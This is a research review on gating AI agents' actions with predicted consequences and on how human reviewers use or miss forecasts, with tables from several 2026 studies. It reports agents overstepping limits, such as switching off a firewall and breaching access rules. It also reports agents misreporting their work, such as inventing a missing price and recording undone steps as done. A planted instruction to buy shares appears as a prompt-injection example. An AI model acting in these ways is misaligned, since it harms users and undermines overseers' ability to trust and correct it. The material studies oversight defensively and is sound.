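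*SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) puts the check on the server that supplies the agent's tools. When the agent requests a tool, the check predicts the resulting state and blocks the request if that state is unsafe. If the state is acceptable but some tools would be dangerous in it, the server removes those tools from the agent's next list. In the researchers' example, an agent with administrator access switches off a firewall to keep its connection open. Without the tool for switching it off, the agent opens only the port it needs. Because the server acts on the prediction, the agent doesn't have to understand or believe it.

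In *JANUS*, Xiong, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a single model, Vanguard, to forecast the rest of a run and then judge whether the run is safe. They rewarded forecasts for matching what happened next and for helping the model reach the right verdict. The aim was for the model to forecast only the events that matter for safety.

### Advisory and binding checks compared

These papers mostly report whether a whole system made agents safer. Zhao and colleagues examined the steps in between. They compared three settings:

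- With *no prediction*, the agent acts on its own judgement.
- With an *advisory* check, the agent may ask a predictor about a proposed action, but it doesn't have to ask, and it can ignore the answer.
- With a *binding* check, the predictor assesses every eligible action, and a gate blocks those with bad forecasts until the agent proposes something acceptable.

The forecasts followed SafePred's approach, with an immediate consequence and a summary of later risks. Four models served as agents, and each predicted the consequences of its own actions. They worked in two environments, HarnessAudit and IS-Bench. HarnessAudit has digital workflows with limits on which tools and records the agent may use and what it may disclose. IS-Bench has simulated household chores with hazards such as water near a live power strip.

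The first number in each table cell measures safety and the second measures completion. For HarnessAudit, both are graded scores out of 100. For IS-Bench, the first is the percentage of runs confirmed as both successful and safe, and the second is the percentage that succeeded, safely or not.

| Environment | Agent | No prediction | Advisory | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarnessAudit | Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 / 83.6 | 73.4 / 84.4 | 85.1 / 82.4 |
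| HarnessAudit | Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 / 88.1 | 70.1 / 88.2 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| HarnessAudit | GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 / 85.7 | 62.5 / 84.2 | 74.5 / 77.3 |
| HarnessAudit | GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 / 89.8 | 75.1 / 83.3 | 78.3 / 85.2 |
| IS-Bench | Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 / 77.6 | 24.2 / 77.6 | 22.4 / 77.6 |
| IS-Bench | Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 / 96.2 | 20.0 / 96.8 | 33.0 / 92.6 |
| IS-Bench | GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 / 98.7 | 28.9 / 96.6 | 21.2 / 94.2 |
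| IS-Bench | GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 / 97.5 | 22.0 / 95.0 | 26.0 / 94.0 |

Binding checks raised the safety scores of all four agents in the digital workflows. Qwen gained eight points in safety and lost only one in completion, while GLM gained ten in safety and lost eight in completion. Gemini's safety gain of 2.7 points may be chance, since the unguarded Qwen agent's score varied by two points across three sets of runs (76.8, 77.4 and 78.8).

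In the household tasks, binding checks clearly helped only Gemini. GLM did worse with them, and the other two agents' results barely changed. The agents finished most of their chores in every setting, but no more than a third of runs were confirmed as safe successes.

Advisory checks helped little in any setting, partly because the agents seldom used them. In the household tasks of IS-Bench, the four agents consulted the predictor in 0% to 16% of runs. GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted it, yet its rate of safe success was 5.5 points lower than when no predictor was available. Since it saw no forecasts, either the tool's availability changed its behaviour or the drop was due to chance. Chance could therefore also explain other differences of this size on IS-Bench.

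In the digital workflows, agents consulted the predictor in 25% to 47% of runs. They changed their next action after about 90% of these consultations, but the recorded rate of unsafe actions becoming safe was only 0% to 20%.

Zhao and colleagues found that using a different model as the predictor did not make the checks more effective. They kept Qwen as the agent and tested Gemini-3.7-Flash and then DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the predictor. Binding checks raised safety by 2.7 points with Gemini and 3.7 with DeepSeek, compared with 8.3 when Qwen checked itself. Advisory checks lowered safety with both outside predictors.

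Binding checks also raised token use per task to 6.3 times the level without prediction in the digital workflows (850,000 against 135,000) and 3.2 times in the household tasks. Every check repeats much of the history and the rules, and every blocked action leads to another proposal and another check. Advisory checks doubled token use in the digital workflows but added only 2% in the household tasks, where agents rarely requested them.

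### How many risks the predictors catch

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models purely as predictors, using recorded runs in which the researchers knew which steps had been risky. The most useful measure is risk recall, the share of truly risky steps that the predictor flags. A predictor can be highly accurate and still miss most of the risky steps. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 steps are risky, and a predictor flags ten of those and no others. It classifies 960 steps correctly, so its accuracy is 96%, but its risk recall is only 20%.

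Several of the tested models kept fairly high accuracy while missing many of the risky steps, and some models with lower overall accuracy maintained their recall better. A team that chose its predictor by accuracy could therefore pick one that misses more risky steps than the alternatives.

Recall generally fell as the horizon grew. The digital tests covered horizons 1 to 6, where horizon 1 is the proposed action itself, and the household tests covered 1 to 3. For several models, recall dropped sharply after the first step while accuracy stayed about the same. The study plots these results as curves without listing the values, so the direction of the change is clearer than its size.

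The curves for Qwen3.5-27B in the digital workflows are typical. The researchers had the model judge a later step either directly or after predicting each step in between, and gave it either the task's full rules or only rules extracted from other examples. In all four combinations, recall was lower at every later horizon than at horizon 1. At horizon 6, with the full rules, predicting the steps in between gave higher accuracy but lower recall than judging directly.

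These models were usually worst at finding delayed harm, even though finding it is the main reason to use a forecast. However, Qwen-AgentWorld, a model trained to predict how agents' environments respond, kept its recall comparatively steady when it judged directly, and some curves for household tasks recovered at later steps. Giving the predictor the full rules also improved recall in some cases.

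A second measure, risk consistency, checks whether the predictor identified the right rule, since an agent warned about the wrong one may fix something harmless and leave the danger in place. Among the steps that either the predictor or the record marks as risky, it measures how often the two agree on at least one broken rule. Risk consistency also tended to fall at longer horizons.

### Replacing the forecast with nonsense

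If an agent is safer because it learns something from a forecast, spoiling the forecast should remove the benefit. Zhao and colleagues tested this by altering the forecasts in the binding setting. They deleted the explanation, replaced it with unrelated text, garbled its key words, or substituted filler of about the same length. In a fifth version, they reversed the whole forecast so that risky actions looked safe and vice versa. They also ran each action in a sandbox and gave the agent feedback on what happened.

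These are the HarnessAudit scores for safety and completion.

| Check | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 / 83.6 | 64.4 / 85.7 | 69.5 / 88.1 |
| Normal forecast | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed forecast | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Sandbox result | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The reversed forecasts produced the best safety scores in the table. Most proposed actions are probably harmless, so a gate that reverses every verdict blocks most of what the agent tries to do. Gemini scored a perfect 100 for safety but achieved almost nothing. The robot predictors that avoided optimism by forecasting failure nearly every time had the same flaw.

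The four milder alterations left the predictor's original risk verdict in place, so the gate could still block the actions that the real forecast had marked as dangerous. The agent lost only the reasons. With unrelated text in place of the explanation, Qwen's safety score rose to 88.6, above its score with the real forecast. Zhao and colleagues take results like this as evidence that agents don't use the content of forecasts faithfully. Qwen's score shows that a check can improve safety without a useful explanation, but it doesn't show how much the verdict itself contributed.

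The explanation seems to help agents complete tasks. Qwen's completion score fell from 82.4 to 71.9 when it received unrelated text, presumably because it had to guess what would satisfy the gate. Deleting, replacing or garbling the explanation lowered both safety and completion for Gemini, which suggests that it made some use of the content.

Blocking and hesitation alone can therefore make an agent safer. To find out whether the forecasts contribute, a team could compare its check with one that blocks the same number of actions at random. Zhao and colleagues didn't run this experiment. If the agent is just as safe and completes just as many tasks with the random check, the forecasts add nothing. Counting only tasks that are completed safely also helps, because an agent can't raise that number by doing nothing.

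The sandbox results show how much a model might gain from better information. Gemini scored ten points higher on safety with real results than with ordinary forecasts, and slightly higher on completion, so forecasting errors had probably lowered its scores. Qwen and GLM did no better with real results than with their own forecasts. None of the three reached 100 on safety, because violations still occurred later in the runs.

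### Agents that ignore or misread forecasts

The recorded runs show some ways a forecast can fail to help. In one, an agent chose to consult the predictor because it was about to make an irreversible compliance filing. The predictor found no risk, and the agent submitted the filing unchanged. The benchmark recorded a violation because the agent had broken a rule about which cases it could access. In two other runs with an advisory check, the agent also treated a score of zero as permission to proceed with its plan.

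In one household run, the agent proposed pouring water from a kettle into a mug beside a live power strip. The predictor correctly forecast the hazard, and the binding check blocked the action and advised switching the strip off. The agent tried, but the simulated strip had no working switch, so the agent proposed pouring again. The danger had not changed. The second forecast included the same hazard but said careful pouring could manage it, and gave a risk score of 0.45. This was below the threshold of 0.7, so the gate let the action through, and the run failed its safety check.

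Agents misuse forecasts even when the forecasts are perfect. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the option of trying out actions in an exact copy of the environment. The tasks were crossing a frozen lake on a grid, navigating a building, handling objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. They measured success, not safety, but both require the agent to turn a prediction into a better choice.

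| Model | Success without simulator | Success with simulator | Tasks in which it used the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 18% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 99.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse on average with the simulator available, one stayed level, and two improved by one or two points. Llama-4-Maverick used the simulator almost every time, and its performance dropped the most. When models had to simulate before acting, average success fell further on every task.

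The models often misread the simulated outcome, or kept replanning without making progress. Runs with more simulations tended to go worse, although difficult tasks may have led to more simulations. Qian and colleagues also found that agents tended to use a simulation to confirm a single guess, as with the compliance filing. They recommend simulating several alternatives and comparing the results.

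All nine models are old by the standards of late 2026. The strongest, GPT-5, raised its success rate on the frozen lake from 77% to 89% with the simulator. Newer models may make better use of a simulator, but Zhao and colleagues recorded low consultation rates, which suggests that models are still reluctant to consult one.

### What a check without foresight misses

Some risks are very hard to catch by looking at one action at a time. Lin and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a shared workspace and later creates a public link to the folder. Each step is routine, but together they publish a confidential document. In an example from Xiong and colleagues, an agent plans to update a graphics driver so that it can train a model. The update is ordinary, but it would break a lighting tool that the agent set up earlier. A check can catch this only if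 it connects the update with the earlier work and predicts the conflict.

Screening the user's request doesn't help much either. Yu and colleagues classified the request as dangerous in only 14 of the 150 high-risk tasks in their phone benchmark. In the other 136, the request sounded harmless and the danger appeared once the agent was using the phone. In one task, the user asks the agent to check the latest post in a notes app, and the post contains a planted instruction to buy shares.

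The best evidence that forecasts themselves can help comes from Xiong and colleagues, who tested Vanguard with and without its forecasting step. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tool-using agents under attack, 9.2% of attacks succeeded without forecasting, and the agent completed 53% of ordinary tasks. With forecasting, 5.4% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 68% of ordinary tasks, as many as with no guard. Extra blocking can't explain the improvement, because the agent also completed more ordinary tasks.

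DreamGuard's results are similar. On one benchmark, it intervened in about 77% of unsafe runs whether it scored the predicted next state or only the current one. Prediction helped mainly by reducing the share of safe runs that DreamGuard interrupted from 25% to 10%.

The improvement was larger on LPS-Bench, which tests whether agents notice dangers while planning long tasks. The rate of unsafe outcomes was 84% with no guard, 21% with Vanguard but without its forecasting, and 7.5% with the full system. The researchers report no completion rate for that benchmark, so some of the drop could come from Vanguard stopping the agent too often. When they replaced Vanguard's forecast with a summary of what actually happened next, the rate fell only slightly further, to 5.3%, so most of the remaining failures would have occurred even with a perfect forecast.

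## Showing the prediction to a human reviewer

People, like agents, can ignore or misread a forecast. When forecasts are nearly always right, checking them closely starts to feel like wasted effort, and a reviewer may have stopped doing so by the time a wrong one appears. Experiments with pilots, engineering students and programmers give some idea of how much forecasts help people and how often people accept bad ones.

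### What predictive displays do for operators

A *predictive display* shows an operator what a vehicle or plant is likely to do next. A remote driver, for example, sees delayed video, so the display uses the driver's steering to estimate where the vehicle will be a few hundred milliseconds from now. According to *Safety, Efficiency, and Mental Workload of Predictive Display in Simulated Teledriving*, such displays partly make up for the delay. Lau, Bernard and colleagues (1988), in *Experimental Evaluation of Predictive Information as an Operator Aid*, reported that predictive graphs helped operators of an MIT research reactor. Yin, Wickens and colleagues (2015), in *Predictive Displays for a Process-Control Schematic Interface*, studied predictions shown on plant operators' schematic diagrams.

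Operators act while they watch these displays, so no action is held for their approval. But their basic task, like a reviewer's, is to look at a predicted future and decide what to do about it.

Wickens and Morphew (1997), in *Predictive Features of a Cockpit Traffic Display*, had flight instructors steer around another aircraft in a simulator. Each pilot flew 60 short encounters. In nine out of ten, the two aircraft were on course to pass within three miles horizontally and 1,500 feet vertically, which counted as a conflict. The basic display drew a line from the pilot's own aircraft to where it would be in 45 seconds if it kept its heading and speed. A fuller display drew a similar line for the other aircraft. The fullest display added a pointer showing where and how soon the two would come closest.

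Both additions reduced the number of conflicts, and pilots reported a lower workload with them. The pilots also had to watch for faint marks at the top of the screen, a stand-in for looking out of the window. They did this equally well with all three displays, so the extra lines don't seem to have distracted them from everything else. With the pointer, pilots more often avoided the other aircraft by turning sideways. The form of a prediction can apparently influence which solution people choose, as well as whether they notice the problem.

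The experiment was small (18 pilots according to the abstract, 15 according to the method section), and nearly every encounter was dangerous, so the pilots had little reason to relax. The displays differed in how much they predicted but not in how accurate they were, so the comparison can't show how well a pilot would cope with a line that pointed the wrong way.

Faster reactions don't always mean better decisions. In *Quantifying the Effectiveness of an Alarm Management System through Human Factors Studies*, Adhitya, Cheng and colleagues asked 61 chemical engineering students to monitor a simulated refinery unit and identify the fault setting off its alarms. In half the tasks, the display also listed alarms an average of 28 seconds before they sounded. Students scored 1 for naming the right cause and 0.5 for naming a wrong cause in the right part of the unit.

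| | Without early warnings | With early warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to a diagnosis | 144 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Average accuracy score, all students | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Average accuracy score, strongest third | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Average accuracy score, weakest third | 0.46 | 0.29 |

The time saved is unlikely to be due to chance, but the small overall drop in accuracy could be. Adhitya and colleagues suggest that the warnings gave students the same information earlier, so students reached the same conclusions earlier, whether right or wrong.

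The weakest students' scores fell even though the warnings led them to look at more of the relevant readings. This result is only a hint, because the researchers grouped the students by the same scores they then compared, and each student diagnosed only two scored faults per display. Still, it suggests a difficulty for approval, since a reviewer can learn that the pressure will rise without learning why, and may then approve a remedy for the wrong fault.

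More than three quarters of the students rated the warnings helpful. A team therefore cannot learn whether a preview improves its reviewers' decisions by asking them whether they like it.

### Advice that is right 65% or 90% of the time

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) examined how this tendency depends on the system's track record. In the study, 193 people received advice that was sometimes based on a bad forecast.

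In each of 120 missions, each person chose between two uncrewed vehicles. A program called the Recommender estimated each vehicle's travel time, fuel use and risk of discovery, allowing for hazards such as thunderstorms. It recommended one vehicle as Plan A, and the person could accept it or switch to Plan B. The program was reliable on 90% of missions for some participants and on 65% for others. When it went wrong, it had left out a hazard or misjudged its effect, for instance by adding 10 minutes to a journey for a storm that would add 14. The map on the same screen gave the correct effect of every hazard, so a careful person could catch the mistake.

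The researchers also varied the explanation. Some participants saw the final estimates and which vehicle did better on each. Others also saw which hazards the program had included and how much it had added or subtracted for each one.

The fuller explanation helped people correctly accept good plans, which they did 94% of the time, compared with 88% with the shorter explanation. A decision counted as correct only if the person also recognised whether the program's information was accurate. People given the fuller explanation also made correct decisions faster, in 13.5 seconds instead of 18. With the shorter explanation, people who had the less reliable program were more likely to get these cases wrong, but the fuller explanation removed that disadvantage.

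The fuller explanation did not help people reject bad plans. People using the 90% reliable program rejected 65% of its bad plans with the fuller explanation and 67% with the shorter one. People using the 65% reliable program rejected 76% with the fuller explanation. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people checked the more reliable program's figures less closely. They didn't track where participants looked, so some may have looked at the figures and misunderstood them.

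The evidence for the drop from 76% to 65% is modest. The drop appeared in a comparison the researchers had planned in advance, but the broader analysis found no clear effect of reliability on how often people rejected bad plans. The high rate of missed errors is much less doubtful. With the better program, people failed to reject about a third of its bad plans, even though the screen showed everything they needed to catch the errors.

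A more reliable forecast still helps, because reviewers see far fewer bad plans, even though they reject a smaller share of them. Suppose, to simplify, that every unreliable recommendation is a bad plan. In 100 missions, the 65% program makes 35 bad recommendations, and reviewers who reject 76% of them let through about eight. The 90% program makes ten, and reviewers who reject 65% of them let through three or four. It is still dangerous to assume that reviewers will catch most of the few bad plans that remain.

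In some ways, the participants had an easier task than a working reviewer. The researchers told them that the program made mistakes and what kind, and after every mission they learned whether the program had been right. They were mostly young novices with little at stake. Experienced operators might check more carefully, or they might have learned to trust the system more.

### Adding the projected outcome and its uncertainty

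Many researchers sort explanations into the three levels of the Situation-Awareness Agent-based Transparency model. At level 1, people see the system's goal and proposed action. Level 2 adds its reasoning, and level 3 adds the projected outcome and how uncertain that is. A preview with an accurate margin of error would supply the level 3 information.

Gegoff and colleagues reviewed earlier experiments and found that people usually make better use of advice as the level rises, often without taking longer. But some experiments showed no benefit, and in at least one, people given more explanation became more inclined to agree with the system and made worse decisions.

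These experiments provide little evidence about the effect of showing uncertainty. In the vehicle experiments, the top level typically introduced the projected outcome and its uncertainty together, so any improvement could have come from either. The fuller display that Gegoff and colleagues tested added the predicted effect of each hazard but no margin of error. A much more direct test would show two groups the same preview but include the uncertainty for only one.

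### Why a plausible preview can be wrong

Participants in the vehicle experiment could check the forecast against a map. A reviewer watching a predicted video usually has nothing comparable to check it against, and may instead judge it by whether it looks like what should happen.

*Foresight at the Event Boundary* (Arriaga Santana, Rosas Scull and colleagues, 2026) compared people's expectations with real and generated videos of falling objects. The researchers filmed a ball, a cube and a spinning top, and cut each recording at the moment of release or impact. Six video models continued the scene. Fifteen people looked at a single frame from each of 20 such moments, read a description of the set-up, and wrote what would happen next. The researchers counted how many people's predictions matched the first event in the real recording, and how many matched the first event in each model's video.

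On average, 61% of people's predictions after a release matched the real event, while 52% matched the closest model. After an impact, the figures were 47% and 39%. If a preview looks plausible to a reviewer, that is therefore some evidence that it is right.

But in one case, a red cube hit the surface and stayed where it was, which only four of 15 people (27%) had expected. The videos from two models, Cosmos-3 and Runway, showed something different, and each matched the predictions of six people (40%). A reviewer who relied on intuition would have been more likely to believe the wrong videos than the right one. A difference of two people in a single case shows that this can happen, but not how often. Some of the disagreement may also come from wording, because one person might write that the cube falls and another that it touches the table.

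A preview can also contain the right event at the wrong time. After a release, the Runway model typically waited 1.73 seconds before the object began to drop, although the fall itself then took about as long as a real one. Over the full video, Runway released the object in 96% of clips, but within the first second it did so in only 23%. A reviewer with a one-second preview would mostly have seen an object hanging safely in place. (Runway received only one still frame, which may explain part of the delay.)

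Another model, Cosmos-Predict-2.5, left the object frozen after 73% of impacts. This error is particularly bad for approval because a motionless scene looks as if nothing has gone wrong. The volunteers who accepted about half of the failing robot clips before their predictor was repaired saw predictions with a similar bias towards favourable outcomes.

### What people miss when they oversee software agents

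Two sets of experiments from 2026 tested people who oversee language-model agents. In one, people reviewed traces (records of the steps an agent has already taken), and in the other they reviewed code that an agent had written. Neither had people review predictions, but the results still matter here because a person who overlooks an error in a record of real events will probably overlook it in a prediction too.

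*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, its actions and regular screenshots.

In the opening study, people gave the agent tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and made one up. Half of the people affected noticed, but none of them arrived at the right answer. The invented price was in the trace, among many other details.

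The next study tested three shorter summaries of finished tasks. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a written summary linked to screenshots, and 65% with a checklist of the answer's requirements together with the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between formats, which may explain some of the gap. But people often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable, which is consistent with the ranking. A robot preview could mislead in the same way if each movement looks sensible and the reviewer never checks whether the cup ends up on the right shelf.

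For the last study, the researchers built the checklist into a new interface that linked every item to its evidence. Each person judged four answers with the original interface and four with the new one, and half of the answers were wrong. The counts below are calculated from the researchers' published averages.

| | Original interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
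| Right answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People spotted wrong answers somewhat faster, but they didn't spot more of them, and they were more confident about the ones they missed. The sample is too small for precise estimates. One cause of the extra confidence was probably the green tick beside each requirement that the agent had supposedly met. The researchers added the ticks based on the agent's own account, so a step that the agent wrongly recorded as done still got a tick. A preview would have the same weakness if a program summarised the forecast with ticks, because every error in the forecast would carry over to them.

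*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), the study of code, had a larger sample of 36 people, who each completed six Python tasks with a programming agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two, it contained a *silent defect*, meaning that it broke one of the requirements but passed the automatic checks. In the other two, the code failed the checks and a comment explained the problem. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

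People fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects with usable results. After 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it, so a team can't identify doubtful approvals by asking reviewers how sure they are.

The time people spent on a task was a better clue. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. Their ratings of their own thoroughness also helped a little. Of the 16 people who caught one silent defect and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. Skill mattered too, with beginners fixing 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers 57%, but each group had only six or seven people.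 Experience with AI agents made no clear difference.

Dissanayake and colleagues expected a visible failure to make people more careful afterwards. People caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the overall catch rate was about 40% both before and after a visible failure. If the effect is real, a single good result was enough to end it, and reviewers in a working approval scheme will normally see long runs of good results.

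### Showing how uncertain the forecast is

A general warning doesn't seem to be enough. Gegoff and colleagues warned participants that the Recommender could be wrong, and Dissanayake and colleagues warned theirs that passing the checks proved little, yet both groups missed many errors. Neither experiment included a group without the warning, so the warnings may have helped somewhat.

A more promising approach is to show the uncertainty in each preview. For a pressure forecast, the display can draw a range instead of a single line and mark where the upper edge crosses the safety limit. For a video, it can play several predicted futures, including the worst, since one clip can't show that another outcome was nearly as likely. It can also give the predictor's record on similar actions. "In tests, 3 of 10 failed grasps looked successful" is easier to act on than "confidence: 87%", especially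 if nobody has checked what the 87% means.

The preview should also separate predicted successes from outcomes the predictor can't assess. The new Magentic-UI interface had different symbols for requirements that the agent had met, failed to meet or been unable to settle. In the study of summaries, people valued learning what the agent had not found and liked the list of assumptions. A rover preview could likewise list firm ground as an assumption, so the driver would know to check the photographs for sand.

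These suggestions are reasonable, but the evidence for them is indirect. A preview that always looks uncertain could also lead to more false rejections, because people in the vehicle experiment who had the less reliable program and the shorter explanation handled good advice worse. Giving people specific information about the case in front of them removed that problem.

### Showing the result of doing nothing

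A preview that shows only the outcome with the action can be accurate and still mislead the reviewer. In the earlier pressure example, the pressure settles at 1.6 with action C, well below the shutdown limit of 2.0, so the preview looks safe. A second line on the same graph, showing a pressure of 1.5 without the action, would let the reviewer see that action C raises the pressure.

The cockpit experiment gives some support for including this second line. Its display extended each aircraft's current course, so until a pilot reacted, it showed the result of doing nothing. Pilots who could see this for both aircraft had fewer conflicts. The alarm study is less encouraging, because its early warnings also described what was about to happen, but they made diagnosis faster without making it more accurate. A forecast of doing nothing probably helps most when the remedy is fairly obvious from the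 picture, as it is with two aircraft on crossing paths. In neither experiment did people compare that forecast with a preview of a machine's proposed action, as a reviewer would.

The two forecasts need the same scale, starting point and horizon. If one graph runs for ten minutes and the other for thirty, or if their vertical axes differ, the reviewer may see a difference that isn't there.

### Asking for the reviewer's expectation first

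*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research on *anchoring*, in which seeing an answer early pulls people's own judgement towards it. People are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. An obvious way to counter this is to have the reviewer commit to an expectation before the preview plays.

The experiment with falling objects shows how to collect a reviewer's own prediction before the preview plays. Participants saw a single frame, then described what would happen next, drew the object's path and rated their confidence. Someone reviewing a robot's action could look at the current scene and the proposed action, mark where the cup should end up, and name the most likely way for the action to fail. The reviewer would then watch the preview and look for that failure in particular.

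A mismatch between the expectation and the preview should lead to a closer look, not automatic rejection. Even a perfect preview would have contradicted 39% of people's predictions after a release and 53% after an impact, so a rule that rejected every surprising preview would block many correct ones. It would also have favoured the wrong videos of the red cube. Even a wrong expectation is useful, because forming it makes the reviewer think about the action before seeing the preview.

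Writing down an expectation takes time, and reviewers will resent doing it for trivial actions. It makes the most sense for the few actions that could do lasting damage.

### Limiting the number of requests

Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising AI systems wears down the abilities needed to supervise them. One cause they give is approval fatigue, the inattention to routine prompts that Anthropic described in Claude Code. They recommend that developers build in deliberate pauses at important moments, and that employers rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue. Their position paper draws on earlier research and does not test these recommendations.

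Asking a reviewer to check fewer requests lets them give each one more attention, but the rest go unreviewed. Suppose a reviewer who checks 200 requests a day catches half of the harmful ones, and would catch 80% if an automatic filter selected only 20 to check. If the filter selects every harmful request, the reviewer stops 80% of them, but if it selects only half, the reviewer stops 40%, which is worse than checking all 200. The filter therefore has to pass on more than 62.5% of the harmful requests (0.5 / 0.8) to improve on full review. A team can replace these invented numbers with its own by testing both arrangements on actions with known outcomes.

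The simplest filter sends the reviewer only the actions that the agent couldn't undo. Magentic-UI asks for approval before irreversible actions and lets the agent do the rest. In a plant or on a robot, the filter could also send the reviewer any action whose predicted outcome is close to a limit, and any type of action whose outcome the predictor has often got wrong.

People in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to leave the agent running while they did other work, and some asked for its questions to arrive together in one interruption. Batching works for questions about preferences but is riskier for previews, because the state of the world may change while they wait, and the predictor would then have to run them again. Several people also wanted to suggest an alternative when the agent asked for permission, instead of only accepting or refusing. Without that option, a reviewer who sees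 a small flaw in an otherwise good plan has to either approve the plan with its flaw or stop the work.

A team can test whether reviewers are still paying attention by mixing in previews of actions that it already knows will fail, with the real controls disconnected. The share that reviewers approve directly measures their error rate. These tests might also keep reviewers more alert, but the experiment with programmers suggests that any such effect fades quickly. The effect of feedback may last longer. Those programmers fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half of the session and 51% in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their earlier solutions turned out. They had also had more practice by then, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the feedback.

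## Comparing the prediction with what happened

Even if a prediction was accurate and the reviewer was right to approve the action, the action can still do harm if something changes before it runs. After approval, the system has to check that the prediction still applies, then compare it with what happens. Over many actions, these comparisons also help the team decide how much the agent can do without review.

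### When the preview is out of date

A forecast starts from one particular state. If someone moves a cup while the reviewer is watching a predicted video of the robot grasping it, the forecast no longer applies. The system can rerun the predictor just before execution and ask for another review if the predicted outcome has changed. This shortens the time between checking and acting, but the state can still change during that time.

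Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, tested what happens in that gap when language-model agents manage computer systems. The checks used current facts, such as whether a dataset had passed validation before the agent put it into use, rather than forecasts. While an action was pending, another program changed the database. Some changes, such as a failed validation, made the action unsafe, while others, such as an updated audit counter, were harmless.

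In one arrangement, a program checked the safety conditions and then wrote to the database as a separate step. When the researchers made the changes happen between the two steps, 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe write, the same share as with no check.

Three other arrangements made the check part of the write itself, and all three prevented every unsafe write in the main test. They differed in how often they blocked the action after a harmless change. The first blocked it if anything in the system had changed, and so blocked it after every harmless change. The second blocked it only if the record that the agent had read had changed, but still did so after 80% of harmless changes. The third rechecked the safety conditions themselves and never blocked the action after a harmless change. However, it protects only against dangers that someone has listed, and it stopped none of five further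 hazards that the conditions didn't cover.

An approval could likewise include the facts that the preview depends on, such as the cup's position to within a centimetre or the exact text of an email. The controller would recheck them when it executes the action, so a harmless change wouldn't send the action back to the reviewer. The system should record these facts itself. When Zheng and colleagues relied on agents to report which version number they had seen, some reported the wrong one, and 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes.

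### Executing a short part before looking again

Even a fresh forecast becomes less reliable as the action proceeds, so many robots carry out only the first part of a plan before they look again. The best number of actions to take before looking again depends on the movement. *PACE* (2026) describes a robot that executed about 30 actions at a time while approaching and carrying a bowl, but only 7 while aligning it with another bowl. The system in *Commit While Futures Agree* (2026) generates three candidate plans, predicts what would happen under each, and executes one of them only as far as the three predictions agree.

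The verifier in *When to Trust Imagination* compares the stored forecast with new camera images as the robot moves. On six real tasks, the robot using it was nearly as fast as when it ran long stretches of actions, and it succeeded more often than when it ran short ones.

| When the robot makes a new plan | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| After every 16 actions | 65.8% | 84 seconds |
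| After every 64 actions | 61.7% | 39 seconds |
| When the verifier's confidence is low, or after 64 actions | 75.0% | 41 seconds |

Each check takes only 0.015 seconds because the verifier reuses the original forecast. The verifier is far from perfect, though. When the researchers ran matching simulated episodes without it, 77.8% failed where the verifier had triggered a new plan, but so did 31.6% where it had let the plan continue.

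When the outcome differs from the prediction, the robot has to plan from the actual state. In an episode from *ChunkAct* (2026), a can slipped out of the gripper, the movement stopped with an error report, and the planner located the can again before the next attempt. Under an approval scheme, the new plan would need its own preview.

### Prediction error as an alarm

To detect a departure automatically, a system needs a measure of the difference between forecast and observation. With a latent world model, the simplest is the distance between two lists of numbers:

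*e*(*t*) = ‖*z*(*t*) − *ẑ*(*t*)‖

Here *ẑ*(*t*) is the predicted state and *z*(*t*) is the state that the encoder computes from the latest camera images. The team then needs an alarm threshold, which conformal prediction can set using only successful runs. In *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026) recorded the highest score in each of 19 successful runs and set the threshold at the highest of the 19. If the next successful run is like the others, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 runs, so the chance of a false alarm in that run is at most 1 in 20.

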